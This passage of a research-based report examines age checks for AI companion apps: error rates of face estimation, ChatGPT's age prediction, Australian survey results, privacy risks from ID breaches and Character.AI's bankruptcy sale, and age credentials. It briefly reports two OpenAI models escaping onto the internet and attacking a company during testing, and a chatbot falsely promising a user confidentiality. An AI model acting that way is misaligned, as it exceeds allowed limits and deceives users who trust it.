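NIST's results support the first claim better than the second. At a pass mark of 25, Yoti's software passed 1% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds, which matches the pattern the trial described. But 6.7% is well above zero, even though the pass mark was seven years above the age limit. Some weaker programs passed more than a third of 17-year-olds.

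Sex makes a large difference as well. The table gives the share of 17-year-olds who passed as 25 or older.

| Born in | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys | Regula, girls | Regula, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% | 7% | 0.3% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% | 2% | 0.0% |

The gap between girls and boys is too wide to be chance, even though the groups are small and the larger figures have margins of error of two or three percentage points. Yoti's program was six to nine times as likely to pass a 17-year-old girl as a boy of the same age and region. Most other programs also passed more girls, though a few passed more boys. A companion app's age check can therefore look strict on average but be several times as likely to pass an underage girl as an underage boy.

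The same bias can work against adult men. In the May 2026 update, Entrust's Onfido program wrongly stopped 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose not to estimate skin tone from the photos. Error rates can differ widely by region. One program from the company Neurotechnology judged 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. In the company's next version, the West African figure fell to 10%, but the rate for boys born in East Asia stayed at about 37%.

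The evidence on skin tone is disputed. Biometric Update reports that Yoti's own tests correctly placed 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds under 21, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points between skin tones. That implies a false accept rate of 0.7% at a mark of 21. NIST measured 4.8% at a mark of 22, although fewer minors should pass a higher mark. The two tests used different photos, and Yoti may do better on the selfies it was built for, but the vendor's figure deserves less weight.

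The Australian trial reported no significant disparity across skin tones. *The Guardian* disputed this after analysing the trial's data, finding the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background (described in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*). Both findings can be true, because software can be equally accurate for light and dark skin overall but less accurate for a particular ethnic group.

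The harshest criticism comes from the Free Speech Union, a campaign group that opposes these checks. It re-analysed the trial and claims that one recommended system would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as older than 16. Hanaoka and colleagues found that estimates are more accurate for children than for adults, so the 40% probably reflects one bad product or a small sample. The group's other complaint, that the trial produced no evidence about disabled people, is harder to dismiss. A condition that affects growth or facial features could plausibly cause large errors, and NIST's summary breaks results down by sex, age, region and eyeglasses, but not by disability.

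Better data would help with these problems. The British government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (DSIT, 2026) treated access to face images for training and testing as the central problem for facial age estimation. Researchers have also paid less attention to errors than to other aspects of age checks. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru et al., 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and found that 52 dealt with rights and access and 46 with privacy, but only 25 with accuracy, error or fairness. Few identified who was responsible when a check wrongly excluded a child, or how the child could appeal.

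### Checks that don't use faces

A check against records seldom mistakes a child for an adult, but it fails adults whom the records don't cover. In 2011, one alcohol company checked people's details against a database and could confirm 83% of the people. The other 17% presumably included some minors, along with adults who had moved house, mistyped a birth date or had too few records. Databases have improved since then, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a current rate.

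Inference from behaviour is the method whose accuracy is hardest to measure. The Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded that it can be effective, and gave school year, electoral enrolment and transaction history as examples of useful signals. A chatbot usually has only the conversations and the account, which are weaker evidence. A 16-year-old who asks for help with a tax form may look older than a 19-year-old who asks for help with an essay.

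### ChatGPT's age prediction

Press reports say that ChatGPT's age prediction misclassifies minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both attribute the figure to *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotic content. They are therefore one piece of evidence, a newspaper's account of an internal problem. That account is good enough to show that OpenAI's system was making mistakes on this scale while the company was preparing the feature, but it is a poor basis for comparison with NIST's rates, which come from a published test with known ages.

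If 12% is an average over everyone from 13 to 17, the rate is probably much higher for 17-year-olds and lower for 13-year-olds, as with age estimates from faces.

According to The Decoder, about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If 12% were misjudged as adults, about 12 million would get the adult version. The consequences depend on what that version allows. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing voted unanimously against the erotic mode, and that the company postponed it indefinitely. Without that mode, a misjudged 15-year-old would still get looser limits on role-play and violence. That is less harmful than erotica, but still harmful for someone who uses the chatbot as a companion.

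TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, some of them long-standing paying subscribers, who were put in the teen version. The article gives no error rate, and we can't estimate one from complaints because most people who are judged correctly have no reason to post about it. On a service this large, even a very low rate would affect many people. A 1% error rate would mean a million wrong decisions for every 100 million adults.

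According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's age predictions also change over time, so a single error rate doesn't fully describe the system. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult in January may be moved to the teen version in March, and an adult who had the adult version may wrongly lose it. Over a year, the share of adults misjudged at least once will be higher than the share misjudged on any given day.

### What a second check changes

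ChatGPT and Character.AI let adults who are wrongly stopped appeal to Persona, which reduces the number who stay shut out. If 80% of the 450,000 adults wrongly stopped in the opening example pass a second check, 90,000 remain shut out, and the effective false reject rate falls from 5% to 1%.

But the 900,000 minors whom the first check stopped can appeal too. If one in ten does and the second check wrongly passes 5% of those, another 4,500 get in, and the total rises from 100,000 to 104,500. On these invented but reasonable numbers, appeals restore access to 80 adults for each additional minor admitted. That is a good trade, which is why a strict first check is tolerable when the second one works.

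The 80% figure is the weak point. Some adults have no suitable document, and some refuse the check on principle. TechRadar quotes one user who would cancel the subscription and delete the account rather than provide a selfie. Error rates leave these adults out because they never complete a check, but they still lose access to a companion app that excludes minors.

### The companion services before they had real checks

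eSafety found that in 2025 Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi relied only on self-declared ages and app store ratings. They hardly assessed users' ages themselves, so there were few assessment errors to measure. Under such a system, the false accept rate is roughly the share of minors willing to enter a false birth date.

Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi told eSafety that they permanently banned or suspended accounts when they found a user below their minimum age. These measures could affect only children the companies had noticed. Similarly, Character.AI's safer version for under-18s protected only teenagers who had given their real age.

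In eSafety's survey, 5% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had ever used an AI assistant or companion app meant for adults, which would be about 125,000 children nationally. Only 2% had used a companion app meant for adults, while 8% had used a companion of any kind, so most of the children who had tried a companion had apparently used only services that didn't claim to be for adults. A perfect age check on the adults-only apps would not have affected their access.

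The survey asked about any past use and ran around the time that Character.AI and Chai tightened access in Australia, so the 2% is a baseline from the period of self-declaration and doesn't measure how well the newer checks work. Asking the same question again would be one of the more useful things eSafety could do.

### Results from Australia's under-16 rule

The largest field test of individual checks is on social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares a survey from just before the rule with a follow-up in March and April 2026. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%.

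Use fell much less. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that 81.5% of the 803 children in the follow-up had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, down from 85.9%. Much of that use doesn't require children to have their own account, because they can browse without logging in or look at a friend's or relative's profile.

The regulator has also published more favourable figures. Account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, and platforms restricted more than five million accounts, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). The ownership figures probably come from eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions*, a survey of parents about six weeks after the rule began. Parents' answers are less reliable here, since the share who didn't know that their child had recently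 used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% in the later survey. Five million accounts is about twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 17, so many children must have had several, and closing one of them doesn't take a child off a platform.

The children who kept accounts mostly hadn't gotten past a check. Half of them (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said a platform had estimated their age wrongly.

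A survey by the data company Pureprofile supports the same conclusion. Only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Out of every 100 children, about 69 had no scan, 15 passed one and 16 failed one. A false accept rate near 50% is far worse than NIST's results for adults-only checks, partly because a 15-year-old is so close to the age limit. But even perfect software would have stopped only the 31 children who were scanned, while scanning all 100 with the same software would have stopped about 52.

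Companion companies face the same problem. A company can buy accurate face-scanning software and still admit most minors if it sends only a few suspicious accounts for a scan, and its published error rate would still look fine. ChatGPT and Character.AI run this risk because a minor whom their behavioural model classifies as an adult is never asked for a selfie.

A rule that some children get around may still affect what they regard as normal. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the rule to 74.0% three months later. If teenagers take up companions partly because their friends have them, a check that stops only some teenagers could reduce use among the rest, though nobody has measured this for chatbots.

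Britain's rule is stricter in form. Lueks and colleagues explain that services carrying pornography must ensure that under-18s can't normally encounter it, and that the regulator's guidance calls for "highly effective" checks and rejects simple self-declaration. None of the four companion services, as they operated in 2025, would have met that standard. But the standard concerns methods, and the methods it accepts include facial age estimation, for which NIST found false accept rates from under 1% to nearly 30% at a single pass mark. A survey is therefore still needed to find out how many children get past the checks on a compliant British service.

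### Getting round the check and going elsewhere

NIST's test excludes disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the software, so the share of minors who get past checks in practice will be higher than its error rates. Minors commonly get around checks by less technical means: entering a false birth date, using an older person's account, or using a tool that makes them appear to be in another country.

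In Australia, getting a parent's help and masking location were both less common than giving a false age. eSafety suggests that children had little need for these workarounds because half of the platforms' remaining young users had never been asked for proof of age. The low figures therefore don't show that few children would use them against a stricter system.

Services can also make evasion easier. Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025, but users who searched for some companions were told that the law restricted the content and advised to use a tool that hides their location. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a method that minors can easily bypass is ineffective, so a block that comes with such advice would hardly count as effective.

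Borrowed accounts are the hardest to stop, because the check on the account holder was correct. Germany requires users to authenticate each time they access certain harmful content, which helps if the adult hasn't also shared the means of logging in. Because a companion remembers its conversations, a teenager who uses an older brother's account leaves a record for the brother to find, and may also find the brother's own conversations. This is a deterrent that video sites lack, but it doesn't apply when an adult verifies a second account and hands it over.

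A check can also push minors to services that don't have one. In the opening example, the check keeps out 900,000 minors. If one in nine of them moved to a service with no check, another 100,000 minors would be talking to a companion, as many as the check admitted by mistake. They might also be worse off, since a service that ignores age rules is unlikely to have good safeguards for self-harm or sexual content.

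Australian children moved between platforms after the social media rule. eSafety found that they used messaging platforms and online games more often. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator hadn't classed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit use rose from 6.1% to 9.4% even though it was on the restricted list, which suggests that some children moved to platforms with weaker checks.

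*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, an obvious alternative to social media. That is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short time, and most children had kept their social media, so they had little to replace. A general assistant is a much closer substitute for a companion app than for social media, and four in five Australian children have already used one.

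## What does each approach cost in privacy?

Checking an app against an audience threshold requires the ages of only a sample of its users, while individual checks require some evidence about every user. For the app with 20 million users in the earlier example, about 300 honest survey answers could show whether it meets a 22.1% limit. Individual checks would have to cover all 20 million people, 18.2 million of them adults.

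Adults therefore give up much less privacy under a threshold. The comparison is closer for minors, because a companion company stores what its users tell it. In the same example, a threshold would leave the conversations of 1.8 million minors on the company's servers, compared with 144,000 minors under an individual check.

### What a threshold needs to know

The anonymous sample survey described earlier is the most private way to apply a threshold, because a leak of 300 ages without names would harm no one.

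Online audience measurement usually relies on profiles. A platform records or guesses each user's age, then sells advertisers access to an age group. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, explains that in most cases the advertiser buys a chance to reach the group and doesn't receive anyone's personal data. ITIF considers this far more private than critics claim, but the platform still has to hold a profile of each person.

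A companion company could estimate the share of its users who are minors by running an age-prediction model over every account. It would then analyse as many people as individual age checks do, and the threshold would lose most of its privacy advantage. To keep that advantage, the rule would have to require a survey instead.

### What each check exposes

| Method | What it exposes | Who sees it | How long it lasts |
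|---|---|---|---|
| Survey for a threshold | Ages of a sample | Whoever runs the survey | Until the count, if nobody links answers to accounts |
| ID document | Name, birth date, photo and usually a selfie | An outside checker | Up to seven days at Persona for ChatGPT |
| Bank or phone operator | Age, and sometimes a name or full birth date | The chatbot company; the bank may learn which app asked | Depends on both companies' records |
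| Face scan on a server | An image of the face | An outside checker | Up to seven days at Persona for ChatGPT |
| Face scan on the phone | Only the result | The chatbot company | The phone may store the result |
| Inference from behaviour | Conversation topics, hours of use, account history | The chatbot company | For as long as the company keeps predicting |
| Credential | That the user is over 18 | The chatbot company; the issuer sees proof of age once | The credential stays on the phone |

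An age check can reveal much more about a user if the checker passes on a birth date instead of just "over 18". When Persona checks a ChatGPT user, OpenAI may receive a date of birth. The United States has roughly 260 million adults and about 22,000 possible adult birth dates, so a birth date alone narrows the search to about 12,000 people. An internet address often reveals the user's town. In a town of 100,000 adults, only four or five would share that birth date, whereas "over 18" would rule out none of them. Users also type a birth date when they sign up, but giving a false one offers some privacy, which a verified date removes.

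Experts disagree about how private face scans are. ITIF considers them more private than ID checks because they don't require users to reveal who they are. Lueks and colleagues don't consider them privacy-friendly in general, because face images are highly sensitive and the checker usually doesn't have them already. People also can't change their faces after a leak or confirm that a company has deleted an image. Both positions are reasonable for a scan on a company's server. Scanning on the phone removes most of the disagreement, because the image never leaves the device.

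Inferring age requires nothing from the user, but on a companion app it may involve analysing intimate conversations. The usual defence is that the company already holds those conversations. Lueks and colleagues partly accept this, but warn that inference gives companies a reason to collect and keep more data, and that it makes surveillance seem normal. Inference also creates new information about the user, such as the label "probably under 18", and similar software could label users by sexuality or mental health.

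Adults can stop ChatGPT from predicting their age by verifying it with Persona, but they have to submit a selfie or an ID. Users who want to avoid both the predictions and the verification have no automatic way to do so and can only email OpenAI an objection.

### Why companion chats raise the stakes

People confide in companions partly because they don't expect to be judged. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that research on this effect concerns how exposed people feel, not how secure their data are. Some of the users they studied couldn't tell what the company kept. One found old chats had disappeared, and another suspected the service still kept data with history switched off.

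Chatbots can add to the confusion about privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two American consumer groups in which a Character.AI "therapist" promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me", although the company stored it.

State attorneys general say that Character.AI's stored chats include sexual exchanges with children and adults, as well as conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists or doctors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

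A stolen driving licence can help a criminal commit fraud, and if it can be linked to a companion account, it can also help with blackmail or expose a gay teenager to hostile relatives. The safest arrangement keeps identities with the age checker and chats with the chatbot company, so that neither holds both. ChatGPT's arrangement with Persona roughly does this, except that both companies have the user's birth date. But a checker that records which app sent each person still holds a list of people who tried to open an adults-only companion.

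### Discord and IDScan

The best-known leak of age-check documents happened at Discord in 2025. On 3 October, the messaging service announced that hackers had obtained user data through an outside customer-support company. Five days later it said that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers also took names, usernames and email addresses.

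The hackers claimed a much larger theft of 2.1 million IDs and data on 5.5 million people, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). Discord called those numbers inflated and part of an extortion attempt. The 70,000 figure is more credible, because Discord notified those users individually and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate, but it is still the company's own count. The support company, 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems, but that dispute is about who was at fault and doesn't cast doubt on the loss of the IDs.

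The contractor had the IDs because it used them to review age-related appeals, so the loss came from the appeals stage. ChatGPT and Character.AI also ask for documents at that stage, after an automatic check has gone wrong. Each adult wrongly judged to be a minor may therefore mean another ID for someone to store.

In the earlier example with 10 million applicants, the check wrongly stopped 450,000 adults. Suppose half of them sent an ID over a year. A company that kept every ID would have 225,000 by the end of the year, three times as many as Discord lost. A company that deleted each one after a week would hold about 4,300 at any time. Deleting IDs quickly is an inexpensive way to limit how many a breach could expose.

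But prompt deletion doesn't help against a hacker who stays inside the system. In September 2026, the identity-verification firm IDScan confirmed a breach after a criminal marketplace offered scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). Another report puts the total at 170 million documents (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). According to Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026), the hackers could see scans as they came in for over a year. Deleting each scan after seven days wouldn't have protected people whose licences the hackers copied on the first day.

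IDScan did not say how many people were affected. Its notice was also marked to be left out of search results, which made it hard to find. The firm checks identities in general, so the scans weren't necessarily made to prove age. The case is still relevant because a document check for a chatbot produces the same kind of record.

The civil-liberties blog Techdirt had already argued in *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) that mandatory checks create "massive, centralized honeypots of sensitive biometric data". Two large losses within a year make it reasonable to plan for a breach, though Techdirt's claim that one is inevitable is too strong for any particular company. AI may add to the risk. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) cites an incident in which two OpenAI models, under test with their safeguards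 turned down, got onto the internet and attacked another company.

### What happens to the chats when a company fails

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that users' data can pass to another company without a hack. According to Constantin, Character.AI wrote in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." After the company filed for bankruptcy, its users' chats became part of the business it was selling.

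The dispute developed over about five weeks:

- **27 October 2026:** The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on selling user data. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. Three days later, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026)).
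- **Early November:** The draft sale contract left out all nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.
- **16 November:** Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed three days earlier, signed a contract. It depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users, and the company's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).
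- **24 November:** California announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They said the buyer wouldn't have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.
- **2 December:** Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The chats would move with the platform so that users could keep their characters and histories.

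The company has a point about continuity, since someone who has talked to the same character for a year would probably be upset to find its memory wiped. But the states objected to what the buyer could do with the chats, and saying the platform will keep running doesn't limit that. An archive like this can also sell cheaply. The buyer is paying $32 million for a platform with more than 21 million US accounts, or about $1.50 per account, including the brand, the apps and the AI models.

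The company's promise to leave out under-18s' accounts only partly answers the most serious objection, because it misses minors recorded as adults. Jones also argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because the company may have used data it had no right to collect. If minors' chats helped train the models, removing the accounts won't remove what the models learned from those chats.

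Neither kind of age rule would have prevented this dispute. The company would have held the adults' chats under either, and the ID images were a minor issue because Persona had told users it would delete them within a week. A rule requiring the company to delete old chats, or to ask users before transferring them, would have done more for adults' privacy than any choice of age check.

### Proving "over 18" without giving a name

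A cryptographic credential spares adults from handing an ID to each service. For the 30-year-old woman in the earlier example, who wanted to open an adults-only companion app, it works as follows:

1. The wallet on her phone creates a secret key.
2. She proves her age once to an issuer, such as her bank or a government office.
3. The issuer signs a credential that contains her birth date and is tied to her key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the issuer could have made it.
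4. When she opens the app, it sends her wallet a random number and asks whether she is over 18.
5. The wallet sends back a proof that it holds a credential signed by that issuer, that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago, and that it has the matching key. The proof incorporates the random number, so nobody can copy it and use it again.

A simpler scheme shows how someone can prove something about a birth date without revealing it. It uses a hash function, which scrambles any input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. For a 30-year-old user, the issuer picks a random secret, applies the hash 30 times, once for each year of her age, and signs the result. It gives her both the secret and the signed result.

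A 30-year-old's signed result is her secret hashed 30 times. To prove that she is at least 18, she applies the hash to the secret 12 times and sends the app the output, along with the signed result. The app applies the hash to the output another 18 times and checks that it reaches the signed result. The app doesn't learn that she is 30, because it doesn't know how many times she applied the hash first. A 16-year-old can't cheat, because his signed result is only 16 steps from his secret. He would have to run the hash backwards twice to find a starting point 18 steps away.

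In the simpler scheme, a user shows the same signed result every time, so two apps could compare records and recognise her, and so could the issuer. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this because the wallet shows that it has a valid signature without revealing it, and each proof looks different even when the same person makes it. Cryptographers have been developing credentials like this since the early 2000s, and Lueks and colleagues consider them well tested. They are more cautious about a 2025 Google design that creates the proof directly from a modern passport or ID card, because it is very complex and relies on recent cryptography.

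Even a good age credential reveals some information about the user. The issuer knows who she is and that she asked for proof of age, though not where she uses it. The app learns that she is over 18 and usually who issued the credential, which may reveal her country or bank. It also has her IP address, her email address if she gave one, and everything she types. If she mentions her name and workplace in a chat, the credential's cryptography doesn't hide them from the app.

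Somebody still has to check an ID at the start, as Kolas objects, so hackers have a target earlier in the process. But that target can be smaller. A bank that already knows its customer's birth date doesn't need to collect anything new. A woman who uses five adults-only services would prove her identity once, instead of sending documents to as many as five checkers.

The European Union has an age-verification app based on this idea. Users set it up with a government ID or a similar credential, and Kolas reports that it uses zero-knowledge proofs, so platforms see only proof that a user is old enough. But in March 2026, when five member states were piloting the app, Lueks and colleagues found that it didn't guarantee unlinkability, which the EU's separate digital identity wallet must provide by law.

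The app may have improved between the two accounts. But hiding a birth date from platforms doesn't by itself stop an issuer from tracing where someone uses the proof. Lueks and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to require specific properties, such as unlinkability and no retention beyond the proof of age. A general duty of "privacy by design" would let providers of very different systems claim compliance.

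### What users say they will accept

People support age checks in general much more than they want to take one. Lueks and colleagues collected surveys that show the gap:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should the government require age checks for pornography? (Australia, 2021) | 78% of adults in favour |
| Should social media users have to verify their age? (US, 2023) | 71% of adults in favour |
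| Are you comfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company? (US, 2023) | About two-thirds not comfortable |
| Would you show proof of age for social media? (UK, 2025) | 37% willing |
| Would you show proof of age for a dating app? (UK, 2025) | 19% willing |

None of these questions was about AI companions. Dating apps are probably the closest comparison, because people also use them for intimate conversations, so the 19% figure is discouraging. But someone who refuses an age check in a survey may accept one to talk to a favourite character.

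People's comfort with age checks also depends on the method. In a 2024 Australian study, about two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID, 38% with a face scan or voice print, and 16% with software that tracked their activity to guess their age. Lueks and colleagues cite the same study as finding that people preferred a face scan to an ID document, so the order of those two is uncertain. The low comfort with activity tracking is clearer, and it is awkward for chatbot companies because ChatGPT and Character.AI both start with that method. A cryptographic token was the most popular method in every age group.

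There is little evidence from companion users themselves. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed in September 2026, one user, who may have been a teenager judging by the researchers' method, described leaving a platform when it asked them to verify their face, because they feared exposure. A single post can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a service can lose users over a check without ever learning their age.

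### Anonymity, speech and exclusion

ITIF opposes age checks for all chatbot users, arguing that adults lose their anonymity, some have no ID, and restricting access to speech raises First Amendment problems. Adults who can't or won't verify their age lose access to conversations that are legal for them. Techdirt says age verification "always ends up as identity verification". That is a fair description of a passport upload, but not of a face scan done on the phone or a well-designed credential.

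Lueks and colleagues warn that once services can check one fact about their users, a government could require them to check nationality or immigration status too. It could also extend age limits to subjects such as reproductive health or gender identity. The concern is reasonable, but it applies mainly to checks based on documents and credentials, since a face scan that only estimates age can't establish someone's nationality.

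Exclusion is easier to measure. An estimated 11% of American adults, nearly 29 million people, have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Far fewer would lose access to a chatbot that asks for an ID only as a last resort. If 11% of the 450,000 adults wrongly stopped in the earlier example had no such ID, about 50,000 would lose access. The real number could be higher, because the adults whom age checks misjudge are mostly young, and 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no such ID. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are also less likely to have a document that the checker accepts.

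Lueks and colleagues expect that offering these groups other ways to prove their age will leave some people with less privacy than others. For example, a German citizen might use a credential that reveals nothing but her age, while a visitor would have to upload a passport.

Checking ages online is similar in principle to checking ID for alcohol sales, as supporters often argue, but it poses a greater privacy risk because a website can keep a copy of the ID, whereas a shop assistant glances at it and soon forgets it. Regulators mainly respond by limiting what the check collects. According to Lueks and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board considers extensive document checks disproportionate for most low-risk services but accepts stronger checks for higher risks such as adult content. The European Commission expects services to choose the least intrusive of the methods that work about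 equally well.

Britain's data-protection code lets a service that children are likely to use either find out which users are children or treat everyone as a child. For chatbots, the second option would let adults stay anonymous if they accepted the teen version, much as ChatGPT does for people who don't log in. This works less well for an adults-only companion because it has no teen version to offer.

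Officials who put children's safety first also see privacy as a reason to keep children off these services. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes Maryland's attorney general as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with "their innermost thoughts and deepest fears". A child who never gets an account has no chats for a company to leak or sell. This is the strongest privacy argument for individual checks, and critics who count only the data the check collects overlook it.

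ITIF's alternative is a "child flag". A parent switches it on when setting up a child's device, the device signals to apps that the user is a minor, and apps with age-restricted content have to block that user. Adults don't have to do anything or reveal any information. But apps treat a device without the flag as an adult's. If half of parents set it, roughly the share who fully use phone controls now, about half of minors would get through, compared with 10% in the earlier example of an individual check.

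The comparison is closer if children can evade stricter checks. Lueks and colleagues argue that more intrusive checks add little protection, because a location-masking tool or a helpful adult can defeat them about as easily as mild ones. They rank parental controls first, checks on the user's own device second and credentials third. For content that criminal law forbids minors to see, they consider credentials the minimum, because the service needs proof that someone has checked the user's age. They also warn that relying on devices would give Apple and Google more power over who can use what.

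Parental controls can also reduce a child's privacy. Lueks and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ+ teenagers looking for support that they don't want their parents to know about. ITIF favours parental controls, but objects for the same reason to a US bill that it says would collect logs of children's chatbot conversations. But a parent can block an app without reading what the child has written.

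## Which approach do current laws on AI companions take?

The newest American laws on AI companions require companies to determine each user's age. Slightly older ones apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. No major law allows an AI companion because enough of its audience are adults, the way alcohol codes allow advertising.

Some laws do depend on the makeup of the audience, but they use it to impose duties. Children's privacy and safety laws, for example, require a company with enough young users to protect them. Advertising codes instead use the audience to grant permission, such as letting a brewer run an advert if its audience is mostly adult.

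| What brings the law into play | Laws and bills | What the company has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The audience | COPPA (US), the Online Safety Act and Children's Code (UK), Vermont's design code | Whether children use the service or are likely to |
| Knowledge that a user is a minor | Most of the 12 state companion laws counted in September 2026 | Nothing, until it has evidence about a user |
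| Offering a companion, or certain features of one | Laws in California, Colorado, Georgia and New York, Australia's codes, the proposed federal GUARD Act | Users' ages, unless nobody gets the restricted features |

### Laws that look at the audience

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. It covers services "directed to children" and any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13. The FTC, which enforces the law, decides whether a service is directed to children by looking at its subject, characters, music and advertising, and at evidence of who uses it. The agency has never set a percentage of child users above which a service qualifies.

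In 2012, the FTC proposed covering services whose audiences were likely to include a disproportionately large share of under-13s relative to the population. This test was close to the alcohol industry's benchmark. The FTC dropped the population comparison from the final rule later that year.

Even with that benchmark, COPPA would have differed from an alcohol code. A brewer has no further duty to the minors watching a television programme once it passes the alcohol test, but a website that isn't directed to children still needs a parent's consent for any user it knows is 11. COPPA doesn't cover 13- to 17-year-olds, the minors Character.AI allowed to register.

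Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 protects everyone under 18. The provider of a service within its scope must first assess whether children can access the service, and can conclude that they can't only if it uses age checks that normally keep them out. If children can access it, the provider must assess whether a "significant number" of them use the service or are likely to. The number can be significant in proportion to all users or in its own right. Ofcom, the regulator, has not set a figure and warns that even a small number may count. The Children's Code, which applies data-protection law to children, has a similar test, and under its guidance, any number that is more than trivial is significant.

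If the two apps in the earlier example had British users, this test would almost certainly cover both the small app, with 15,000 minors, and the large one, with 1.8 million. A census-based threshold would not cover the large app.

One test in Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, covers services where minors make up at least 2% of the audience. An app would need more than 49 adults for every minor to stay below that, compared with 3.5 under a census-based threshold. Minors make up 9.7% of Character.AI's audience, almost five times the limit.

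Vermont also requires covered companies to use "proportionate" age assurance, so only companies that meet the audience test must run individual checks. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has sued to stop the law. According to *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026), the group argues that the state hasn't clearly defined "proportionate" and offers no safe harbour to companies that choose one method over another. The complaint is fair, because false accept rates vary so much between products.

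### Where chatbots stand in Britain and the EU

The Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and for services where users share content with each other. Character.AI probably falls within it because users publish characters for other people to chat with, but an app where each user talks only to a private companion may not. Services that publish their own pornography have to check ages, but that duty excludes text-only pornography, which is what sexual role-play usually produces.

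In February 2026 the British government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content, such as child abuse images, to all chatbots. Those duties wouldn't stop a 14-year-old from having a chatbot girlfriend, or by themselves require an age check. The Children's Code applies more widely, since nearly every companion app processes personal data.

The EU has no age limit for AI companions either. Under its AI Act, companies must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and may not exploit a person's age to manipulate them in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but it was written for services that spread users' content to the public, and a private chat doesn't fit that description well. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and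 AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

Data-protection law has had more effect. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had no effective way of checking ages. In practice, the law requires individual age checks, though legislators did not write it with AI companions in mind.

### Laws that depend on what the company knows

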